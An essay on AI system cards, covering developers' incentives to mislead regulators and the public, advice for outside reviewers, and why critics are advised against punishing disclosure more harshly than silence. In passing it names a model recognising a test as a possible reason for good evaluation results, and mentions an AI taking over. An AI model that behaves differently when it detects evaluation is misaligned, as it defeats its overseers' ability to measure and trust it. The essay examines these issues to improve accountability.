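In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, one critic expects system cards to get worse, mainly because developers will have stronger reasons to mislead. As models become more dangerous, a developer that still wants to call the risk low will have to stretch the evidence further. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, and companies will see more clearly what they would lose by slowing down. The critic expects companies to keep information from their own governments to avoid regulation, and from foreign governments to avoid military conflict. Companies would also have reasons to mislead the public and their own staff.

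Honest developers could publish worse cards too. The critic expects them to run more tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the released one, and to rely more on private information as they accumulate valuable research secrets. Outsiders will also have less time to examine a card before something goes badly wrong.

Using AI to write the cards adds another risk. Staff won't rely on models that write them badly, but as models improve, a busy team may start accepting their drafts before they are good enough to rely on safely.

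The critic acknowledges that some forces counter the pressures to mislead. AI can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than people can, developers may try harder as more depends on the cards, and outsiders will have more reason to examine them. The critic expects these forces to be weaker, but doesn't say how anyone would measure a card's quality, so the forecast is hard to test.

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its research speed that METR found most informative, which fits the forecast. But its September card gives a much better description of how it elicited some biology results than its 2025 card did. The cards' growing length isn't evidence either way, because a longer card can be better or worse. Grading the biology sections of the latest cards against STREAM and comparing them with the 2025 grades would be a fairer test, at least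 for biology.

The critic's main advice to outsiders is to review the cards critically:

- check whether each conclusion follows from its premises, and whether the premises are realistic
- look for other explanations of a good result, such as a model recognising the test
- ask the people who designed an evaluation what they make of the results
- tell the developer's staff what is wrong, and keep a prioritised list of improvements for them
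- publicise the findings

Simula has already done something similar by comparing the June Claude card with earlier cards and competitors' cards. The third suggestion may be the most useful, because a test's designers often know its weaknesses best. For instance, SecureBio's retest of o3 found an improvement that OpenAI's version of the virology test did not show.

The critic also wants developers to give reviewers their best internal models so that reviewers can keep up. This would save time, but reviewers would then rely on a developer's model to find fault with that developer.

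Outside reviews could also help people inside the companies. The critic thinks it very plausible that, if a developer builds an AI that takes over, most of its employees will have sincerely believed, on flimsy evidence, that it wouldn't. Writing something down may do little by itself, but staff who expect a hostile expert to read it have a reason to check it first, which gives the third premise in the case for disclosure a better basis.

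### When silence pays

If critics attack only what developers publish, a developer can protect itself by publishing less. Suppose a company would lose 10 points of reputation by admitting a training mistake. If it keeps quiet, it loses 2 points from general complaints about secrecy, and there is a 10% chance that the mistake leaks and it loses another 30. Its expected loss from keeping quiet is 5 points, so it does better by not admitting the mistake.

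If critics raise the penalty for silence from 2 points to 8, the company's expected total loss from staying silent becomes 11, and it does better by admitting the mistake. Critics could also reduce the loss from an admission to 4 points by giving the company credit for its honesty.

The LessWrong critic therefore argues that a shoddy system card is better than none, and that outsiders shouldn't be more hostile to a company that publishes a bad card than to one that publishes nothing. Otherwise they would hurt the more open companies and teach every company to disclose less. The critic suggests that when a company admits to a mistake, reviewers should criticise its excuses, then name the rivals that haven't said whether they made the same mistake and call on them to answer.

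This is good advice because critics learn from the admission what to ask other developers, which they might not have thought to ask before. A rival can still give a vague answer or lie, but a lie is riskier than silence if an employee later contradicts it.

Reviews of disclosures can make a company that publishes look worse than companies that don't, unless reviewers also name the ones that published nothing. In the first reviews of the EU's training-data summaries, Microsoft got a failing grade, while OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries to grade. Blankvoort and colleagues named those three companies and called the missing summaries their most worrying finding, so readers couldn't conclude that Microsoft was the worst of the group.

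Readers can also punish candour without meaning to. In *notes on claude 4 system card*, a LessWrong commenter writes that, in their experience of audits, a long list of problems means nobody had time to look for the hard-to-find ones. This may be a fair inference about Claude 4, but Anthropic could have avoided the criticism by reporting fewer problems, which would have left readers worse informed.

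In July 2026, the AI researcher David Rein defended long safety reports as a norm worth keeping, while Andy Jones doubted that the norm holds. It was weak in 2025, when GPT-4.1 and apparently Grok 3 came out without system cards. By September 2026, Campsie and colleagues wrote that most models come with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports. But this is only a norm of publishing something, and much of what makes the long reports valuable is still voluntary. California requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, which a company could probably do in far fewer than 200 pages.

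### Trust that nobody has earned

A shoddy card could still be worse than none if it made people trust a model they would otherwise have treated with caution. The essay *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* warns that weaker cards make safety language "too fluent", so that public confidence can stop reflecting the evidence. Someone who knows only that a developer has published 300 pages might reasonably conclude that it did a lot of work and then wrongly assume that the model is safe.

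O'Neill's evidence doesn't clearly support this fear. According to the abstract of her chapter *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, many British institutions that had to become more transparent are apparently less trusted than before. But in the Reith Lectures she doubts what people tell pollsters about trust, because those who claim to distrust institutions mostly keep using them. Likewise, a customer might call AI companies untrustworthy in a survey but still give their chatbots confidential documents.

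Ben-Shahar and Schneider identify a more specific danger, which is that a required disclosure can help a company defend an oppressive contract term. American courts can strike out such a term, often because the company hid it. A company that gave the customer the required form can argue that it hid nothing, even if the customer had no realistic chance of understanding the term. Developer A could try the same defence after an accident by pointing to the warning on page 212. Courts and regulators can limit this danger by asking both whether the developer published the warning and whether the affected people could reasonably have found and understood it.

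Withdrawing the documents would be a poor remedy, because careful readers also use them to find that a developer's confidence is unjustified. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, describes finishing a 120-page document full of statistics and methodology and finding that the best defence of its conclusions was that the company might have had other, unpublished reasons for them. A reader who saw only a one-page announcement of the same conclusions could easily have assumed that the full report contained the evidence.
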